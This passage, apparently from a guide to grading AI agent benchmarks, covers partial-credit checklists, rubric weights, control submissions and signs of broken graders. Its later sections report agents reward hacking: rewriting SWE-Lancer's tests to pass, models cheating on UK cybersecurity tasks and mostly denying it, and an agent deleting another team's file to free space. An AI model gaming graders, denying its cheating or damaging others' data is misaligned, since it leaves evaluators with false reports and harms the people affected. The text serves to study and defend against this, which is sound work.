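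Results on individual tasks changed much more. Vrdoljak and colleagues give a task about cancelling jobs in a queue as the clearest example of a gate's effect. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run of this task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. If the gate caused all ten zeros, this task accounts for an eighth of the runs that gates set to zero across the benchmark.

### A checklist built from the task and its tests

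Experts need a lot of time to write a good rubric for every task. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, propose a cheaper method for benchmarks that already have a pass-or-fail grader. It works as follows:

1. People write one set of rules for all checklists. For example, each item must make sense by itself, must not repeat another item, and must quote the task's instructions.
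2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a task's instructions and its official grader, then writes a checklist. It doesn't see any agent's run or a reference solution. Code confirms that each quotation is genuine and that any test an item cites exists.
3. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of a run and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" for each item. It may rely on tool results and file contents, but not on what the agent says it did. It abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence.
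4. Software divides the number of "yes" answers by the number of "yes" and "no" answers.
5. Software adds the official result as one more item, which is "yes" for a pass and "no" for a fail.

Three runs of a task about analysing sales data failed the official grader. The log showed that one had met three of the nine checklist items, another five, and the third all nine. The official result counts as a tenth item, so that a failed run can't get full marks, and the scores are 3/10, 5/10 and 9/10. The third run had apparently done everything right, but the official grader rejected the file it saved.

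When a run passes the official tests, the software also changes every item those tests cover to "yes". When a run fails, the software leaves the items unchanged, because the overall verdict doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

Qin and colleagues tested the checklists on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks. They left out the official result and measured how well a score based only on the log predicted it. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random passing run scores higher than a random failing one, counting ties as half. The checklist scores had an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same model gave each run a single overall score.

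An AUC of 0.689 is modest, since guessing would give 0.5. The advantage over a single overall score is uncertain. Qin and colleagues compared the methods on identical runs and found a difference of 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118.

A partial score that always matched the official verdict would add nothing, so agreement with human judgements of progress is a better test. When people compared runs of the same task, the checklist agreed with their preferences 73% of the time, and the single overall score agreed 61% of the time. This test covered only 96 runs on 12 tasks.

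Scoring progress is difficult partly because a log may not show what went wrong. People who read only the logs gave passing runs an average of 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failing runs 7.9.

### Changes hidden behind the same verdict

Qin and colleagues built their method to study skills, which are written instructions an agent can consult for a particular kind of work. They compared 1,946 pairs of runs, where the agent had a skill in only one run of each pair. In 879 pairs, the agent failed both runs, so pass-or-fail grading showed no effect from the skill in those pairs.

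The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs (about 184) and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7% (about 164). Scoring the same run twice typically changed the result by much less than 0.10, so most of these changes probably reflect real differences between the runs.

It is less clear whether the skills caused these improvements and declines. Agents' behavior varies between runs even when nothing else changes, and that variation would also produce similar numbers of each. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to compare pairs of runs without a skill and see how often their scores differ by the same amount.

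A partial-credit score can help show what an agent left undone. One Terminal-Bench task required an agent to build a software package and serve it to other computers. In one failed run, the agent met four of the six graded items. The package had the right name, version and contents, but the agent never built a distributable file or started the server. A developer can act on these details more easily than on a fail alone.

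### What abstaining does to the score

The score excludes any item on which the model abstains. Suppose a checklist has ten items, and the answers are four "yes", one "no" and five "abstain". The score is 4/5, or 0.80. If the five abstentions counted as "no", it would be 0.40. Excluding them amounts to assuming that the agent would have scored as well on those items as on the other five.

Counting abstentions as failures makes the scores look better at separating passing runs from failing ones. When Qin and colleagues tried it, the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 0.338 to 0.445. Some of that increase is automatic, because the software has already changed most abstentions to "yes" in runs that officially passed, so counting the rest as "no" mainly lowers the scores of failed runs.

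Qin and colleagues exclude abstentions from the score and report the share of items that the model could decide. Readers can then distinguish a score of 0.80 based on five of ten items from one based on all ten.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model abstained on 42.1% of the items. The researchers compared a successful run with an unsuccessful one on each task, and the two runs tied in 58 of the 74 pairs that could be scored. The logs show what the agent changed, but often not whether the change works, so this benchmark still needs its official tests.

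### A high mean score with nothing finished

Consider two agents on ten tasks. One scores 0.7 on every task. The other fully solves five tasks and gets nowhere on the rest.

| Agent | Mean score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.7 on every task | 0.70 | 0 of 10 |
| Solves half | 0.50 | 5 of 10 |

Under a partial-credit formula, an agent can win on mean score without finishing any task. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes an evaluation of agents that repair faults in computer clusters. The evaluation gives 0.20 for detecting the fault, 0.30 for diagnosing it, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no further damage. An agent that detects and diagnoses every fault correctly and causes no further damage, but never fixes a fault, would score 0.70.

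Whether that agent is worse depends on who uses its work. An engineer who gets a correct diagnosis can finish the repair quickly, but a customer waiting for $80 gains nothing from an agent that has only verified their identity.

A blocker can reflect this difference. With the refund task's cap of 0.5, an agent that never issues refunds can't average more than 0.5, so at best it ties with one that fully handles half the customers. Under this cap, two customers who get everything except their money count as much as one who gets full service. If the shop thinks this is too generous, it should lower the cap.

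Evaluators can also report the full-credit rate, the share of runs that earn full marks, beside the mean score. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, calculates both from the same checks. Bank-World goes further and counts the runs with zero, partial and full marks. These are the results for its single-turn tasks, on which each model made 200 attempts:

| Model | Mean score | Zero | Partial | Full |
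|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 71 | 19 | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 95 | 28 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 121 | 11 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 finished more tasks than Gemini 4 Argon but had a lower mean score because Gemini earned more partial credit. Opus had only four partly successful runs, while Gemini had 28. Those 28 runs all met the mandatory requirements, and the published figures imply that they averaged about 0.91, so most were close to complete. The difference between the two models is well within the uncertainty on either measure, so neither ranking is secure.

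The full-credit rate also has a weakness, because it treats every criterion as essential. In the refund task, the agent that issues the refund but is curt doesn't get full credit, although the customer has the money. An evaluator can add a third figure, the share of runs that pass every gate and blocker. Heiner and colleagues rank agents on sudo L7 by a similar measure, a pass rate that depends only on the two most severe categories of criteria. Their software also calculates a weighted partial score, but the leaderboard doesn't rank by it.

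### Who decides the weights

Weighting the refund at 0.4 and tone at 0.1 is a judgment that the refund matters four times as much, and another shop might reasonably choose different weights. The Kubernetes evaluation gives an agent 35% of the diagnosis marks for naming a related category of fault instead of the right one, and nothing in the task makes 35% more correct than 25% or 50%.

Weights can also fail to match what their authors believe. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, criteria with higher weights tended to get fewer votes. The panel was five expert characters played by GPT-5.5, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the human experts were wrong, but it is a good reason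 to have a second expert review the weights.

The same paper calculates, for each rubric, the share of the marks a run would keep if it failed only the essential criterion with the smallest weight. The average was 95%. The calculation doesn't take into account blockers and gates, which exist to prevent a run from scoring well after failing something essential.

An evaluator can test how much the weights matter by changing them and recalculating the scores. Lau and colleagues normally give criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10 points according to importance. They also tried equal weights, a flatter scale, a much steeper one, and tripling the weight of each category of criteria in turn. GPT-5.4 stayed first among nine models every time, and the only change in the ranking was a swap between two adjacent models with scores of 53.6% and 53.2%.

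This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on those particular numbers, but it may not apply to shorter rubrics. With an average of 150 criteria per task, changes to a few weights tend to cancel out. The refund rubric has only five criteria, and equal weights rank the agent that doesn't pay the refund above the curt one that does. Scores can also change when rankings don't, so a claim that an agent "scores 58%" still depends on the weights.

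### Overlapping criteria and easy marks

Overlapping criteria change the weights unintentionally. Suppose the refund rubric had separate criteria for calling process_refund, adding a row to the database and paying the right amount. The agent could then lose marks three times for one failed payment, and would earn them three times for a successful one. The author can look for overlap by imagining a single error and counting how many criteria would fail. If several criteria nearly always pass or fail together, the author should merge them or divide a single weight between them.

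Easy criteria raise everyone's score. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple desktop software, includes checks that the agent has not damaged existing files, so agents that completed no tasks still got a small score. The Kubernetes formula appears to have the same weakness, since an agent that does nothing would normally cause no further damage and earn 0.20.

Turning such checks into gates solves this problem, because an agent then gets no marks just for doing no harm. The grader's author can also make sure that an idle agent scores zero, which Vrdoljak and colleagues require before they accept a task. In the refund rubric, the tone criterion would need to fail when the agent sends no message. Otherwise, an idle agent would earn marks for tone.

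Easy steps that belong to the task are harder to deal with. Finding the order and verifying the customer are together worth 0.4, and almost any current agent can do both. These marks help a developer see where a run stopped, but they make weak agents look closer to success than they are. On MacAgentBench's multi-application tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 48.6% but had a partial score of 64.1%. Two weaker agents each completed 1.4%, with partial scores of 12.9% and 8.9%. The partial scores suggest that the first gets further, but neither is close to being useful.

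### Findings that nobody listed

Partial credit is harder to calculate when the list of correct results is incomplete. Hamblin, Song and colleagues faced this problem in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents review proposals for changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes. The agent lists flaws in a proposal and suggests revisions. The rubric comes from the project experts' own reviews of that proposal.

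The benchmark scores each criterion 1 if the agent's findings satisfy it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. An agent may also find a real flaw that the experts missed. Marking it wrong would be unfair, but crediting it would require someone to verify it, so the benchmark doesn't judge such findings and they don't affect the score.

The criteria form a tree grouped by topic, and each has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 relative to others in its group. In one group, the criteria have weights of 2, 1 and 3. An agent that satisfies the ones with weights 2 and 3 and doesn't address the other gets:

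```
(2 * 1 + 1 * 0 + 3 * 1) / 6 = 0.833
```

If it contradicted the remaining criterion instead, the score would be (2 − 1 + 3) / 6 = 0.667.

The penalty is meant to discourage agents from listing every possible criticism in the hope that some will match. Grok 4.6 at its high reasoning setting contradicted the experts 2.1 times per proposal, and the penalty lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 with 1.2 contradictions per proposal.

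The penalty doesn't stop all guessing, because an agent can add any number of irrelevant comments without losing marks as long as none contradicts the experts. A maintainer would have to spend time reading those comments. The scores also measure agreement with one group of reviewers. An agent that found five serious flaws the experts had overlooked would get no credit for them, and one that correctly disagreed with the experts would lose marks. Having a person check a sample of the unjudged findings would show how often this happens.

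In the refund task, the same approach would suit the agent's advice to the customer. The grader can ignore a correct extra tip about returning the damaged item, but it should deduct marks if the agent says the money will take 60 days when the shop's policy is five days. Unlisted changes to the database should still fail the run.

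## Testing the grader before trusting its scores

A grader is software, so its author can test it like any other program, by running it on control submissions, which are solutions whose correct verdict the author already knows. Calibration needs dozens of human labels to estimate how often a grader errs on real runs. Controls take much less work, and they can expose a fault before any agent attempts the task.

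### What each control reveals

| Control | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full marks | The task is impossible, or the grader rejects correct work |
| Untouched environment | Zero | The grader gives marks for the starting state |
| Agent that does nothing | Zero | The grader or the harness treats silence as success |
| Different valid solution | Full marks | The grader requires one particular method |
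| Lazy solution that does only the easy part | Low score | The grader checks too little |
| Cheating solution | Fail | An agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task |

Running an idle agent tests how the harness handles an empty reply, which grading the untouched environment does not. τ-bench accepted empty replies on many airline tasks.

The reference solution and the untouched environment are the easiest controls to make, but they miss many faulty tests. SWE-bench's tests pass both controls by design, yet OpenAI's audit found that many were unfair. Running the grader on a different valid solution can reveal tests that are too narrow, and an incomplete solution can show where they cover too little.

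For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues run the basic controls automatically. The software that builds each task's environment grades the reference solution, the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. It rejects the task unless the reference meets every criterion and the other two meet none. Checking only the total score would not be enough, because a failed gate also sets the total to zero, which could hide a criterion that the untouched code already meets.

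Some tasks also come with further controls:

| Control | Tasks with it | Tasks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative valid solution | 35 | 65 |
| Adversarial solution, such as one that edits the tests | 30 | 70 |
| Lazy solution or one that does nothing | 42 | 58 |

More than half of the 100 tasks have none of these. A senior engineer reviewed every task, including its grader and some trial runs by a leading model, but a reviewer can easily overlook a valid solution that nobody has written. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders on a sample of runs, which would give a better idea of how often the graders are wrong.

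### A control set for the refund

Controls for the refund task can be short recorded runs, each with the database it leaves behind:

| Control run | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the customer, reads the policy, pays $80 and explains why | Pass | Whether the task and grader work at all |
| Stops without calling a tool or replying | Fail | Marks for doing nothing |
| Says "I have refunded your $80" but never pays | Fail | Trust in the agent's claims |
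| Reads the policy first, checks the shipping status, then verifies and pays | Pass | Tolerance of another route |
| Refunds two damaged items for $50 and $30, where the shop allows it | Pass | Tolerance of another end state |
| Pays $80 twice | Fail | The number of refunds |
| Pays $80 and then verifies the customer | Fail | The ordering constraint |
| Pays $80 and deletes another order | Fail | Damage elsewhere |

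Each bad run should be a copy of a good one with a single fault. Suppose the run that pays twice also sends its email to the wrong address. The grader may reject it for the email, and the author will wrongly conclude that it can detect a double payment. The test should therefore compare the list of failed criteria as well as the verdict:

```
for control in controls:
    first  = grade(control.run)
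    second = grade(control.run)
    assert first.failed_criteria == control.expected_failures
    assert second == first
```

Grading each run twice would catch a grader that changes the database, like the earlier one that left the reference solution's changes behind. Criteria that an LLM judges need more repeats and a minimum share of correct verdicts, since it's normal for an LLM's verdict on the same run to change occasionally.

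The author should rerun the set after any change to the grader, its prompt or its model. When a reviewer finds a wrong verdict on a real run, that run can become a new control, just as programmers add a test for each bug they fix. The set will still cover only the faults that someone has thought of or seen.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The broadest check of existing graders is the study by Zhu and colleagues, whose findings on individual benchmarks appear throughout the earlier sections. They selected 17 widely used agent benchmarks from those that eight major AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 and some that had won academic awards. They drew on these benchmarks' best practices and known faults, advice on software testing and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and how developers report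 results.

Several items on the checklist amount to controls. A benchmark should have an automatic solver that proves its tasks are possible, and its developers should publish the scores of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, chosen because they were popular and covered a range of abilities: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. All ten had shortcomings in their reporting, and the developers of eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmark's design.

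These counts don't show how serious the flaws were. WebArena's grading errors raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, while SWE-Lancer's let an agent score 100% without solving any tasks. The counts also cover only ten popular benchmarks, some of which have changed since.

The study then used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web applications, while it was still in development. This reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. Most or all of the reduction seems to come from correcting the faulty log search described earlier.

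Zhu and colleagues found another fault because agents kept passing one type of attack. The attack requires the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could also contact the server directly. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%.

The CVE-Bench result is good evidence that a systematic check can find large errors, but weaker evidence that another team using the same checklist would find as many, because Zhu is also first author on the CVE-Bench paper and knew the benchmark well.

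### Results that suggest a broken grader

Controls can miss faults that become obvious once agents run. A common sign is a task that no agent ever passes, which is more suspicious the more trials there have been. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail five trials in a row 77% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 0.6% of the time. Vrdoljak and colleagues have a model attempt each new task five times and require the task's author to investigate if it never succeeds, since "five zero runs also look like a broken grader". If the reference solution passes, the task is at least possible, but the grader may still require something the instructions don't mention.

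Partial scores can raise the same suspicion. On ExpertCrowd-SWE's hardest task, which involves the CirC compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. Such different models may all have met the same minor criterion and then stopped at the same obstacle. The obstacle could be a hard engineering problem or a requirement that only the task's author knew about. Reading the transcripts can help determine which.

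Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for results that don't match a task's difficulty. Easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and hard tasks may contain a shortcut if agents succeed only on those. For example, if a support agent can't make a simple $80 refund but passes every case involving a disputed charge and two accounts, the evaluator should check whether an agent that does nothing would also pass the harder cases.

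It is also suspicious when a weaker or less careful agent beats a better one. This can happen when the grader contradicts the instructions, as in the METR tasks that required agents to exceed a score they had been told to reach. The fault can be as small as one character:

```
instructions:  Reach a score of 0.90.
grader:        pass if score > 0.90      # should be >=
```

Anthropic says this fault penalised models like Claude for following the instructions, but it doesn't say how many runs failed for this reason or how much the scores changed.

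A reference solution could easily fail to reveal this fault, because it may score well above the target. A control that scores exactly 0.90 would reveal it. If the shop accepts claims "within 30 days", the refund task needs similar controls, with one order that is 30 days old and another that is 31 days old.

Even METR, which specialises in testing agents, has since had to repair or discard about a third of its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40 others. It usually revised tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or they made cheating easy.

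### Reading both passes and failures

A transcript can show whether a verdict was fair. Anthropic says that when a failure is fair, it should be clear what the agent got wrong and why. For a pass, the tool results should contain evidence that the agent did what the task required.

People naturally read the failures because those runs seem to need an explanation. Reviewing only failures can raise a score but not lower it, since it turns some fails into passes and leaves every false pass in place. Reviewing only passes has the opposite effect.

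METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how much testing a grader can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. Reviewers read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Separately, a language model searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. People confirmed 14 of these, and METR changed them from passes to failures.

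The estimated time horizon depends on which corrections METR applies:

| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |

Correcting only the unfair failures gives the highest figure, and correcting only the false passes gives the lowest. Making both corrections gives about the same estimate as making neither, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. All four figures fall within the 95% interval around METR's main estimate, which runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the corrections didn't change its conclusions about the model. METR still calls its search for faulty tasks "highly biased" because it covered only failed runs and would have missed tasks that were too easy to pass.

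Automated searches help when there are many runs to review, but people still need to read them. Nearly half of the 27 flagged runs were not cheating. The same search had found 95% of the known cases in an earlier collection, but those came from other models, and a new model may cheat in ways the search misses. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation now runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and has several people check them before it finalises the scores. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

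### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task prohibits, to get a better result. This can make an agent's score wrong even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

Cheating is common enough to affect published results. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, and that analysing their written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

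When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate an agent's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the agent for work it didn't do. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can report the score under each treatment, as METR did.

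Cheating rates also vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

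This variation can ruin a comparison. Suppose two agents each solve half of the tasks on which they don't cheat, and the grader passes every run in which an agent cheats. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs would score about 50%, and one that cheats in 62.8% would score 81%. The effect is likely to be smaller in most evaluations, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating. Its definition of cheating also includes behaviour that a good grader would catch. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A grader that checks for unwanted changes would fail that run.

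### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

The most basic protection is isolation, which means the agent can't read or change the grader, the correct answers or the recorded results. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lacked this isolation. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could score 100% without solving any tasks by replacing the benchmark's tests with ones that always pass. Their finding doesn't mean that the agents on the leaderboard had done this.

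ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps its tests, reference solutions and a clean copy of the code in a part of the system the agent has no permission to open. It also removes access to the project's later history, where the agent might find related changes, and disconnects the agent from the internet. The instructions tell the agent that hidden tests will grade its work and that it must not modify the existing ones.

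Even when the tests are hidden, the instructions should state the requirements. Clear instructions are fairer and may also reduce cheating, since METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often agents cheat.

Each trial also needs a clean environment. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading project history left from earlier trials. Leftover data can also lower scores. If one refund trial leaves its $80 payment in the database, the next agent may correctly decline to pay again, and a grader that expects a new refund will fail it. Several trials can then fail for the same reason, so running more of them makes the result look more certain than it is.

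An evaluator can test these protections just as they would test the grader. Before the first real trial, a script with the agent's permissions can try to open the grader's files and change a recorded result, and both attempts should fail. After each reset, another script can compare the database with the original copy. If either attempt succeeds or the database differs from the copy, the harness should stop the evaluation, because any scores would be hard to interpret.
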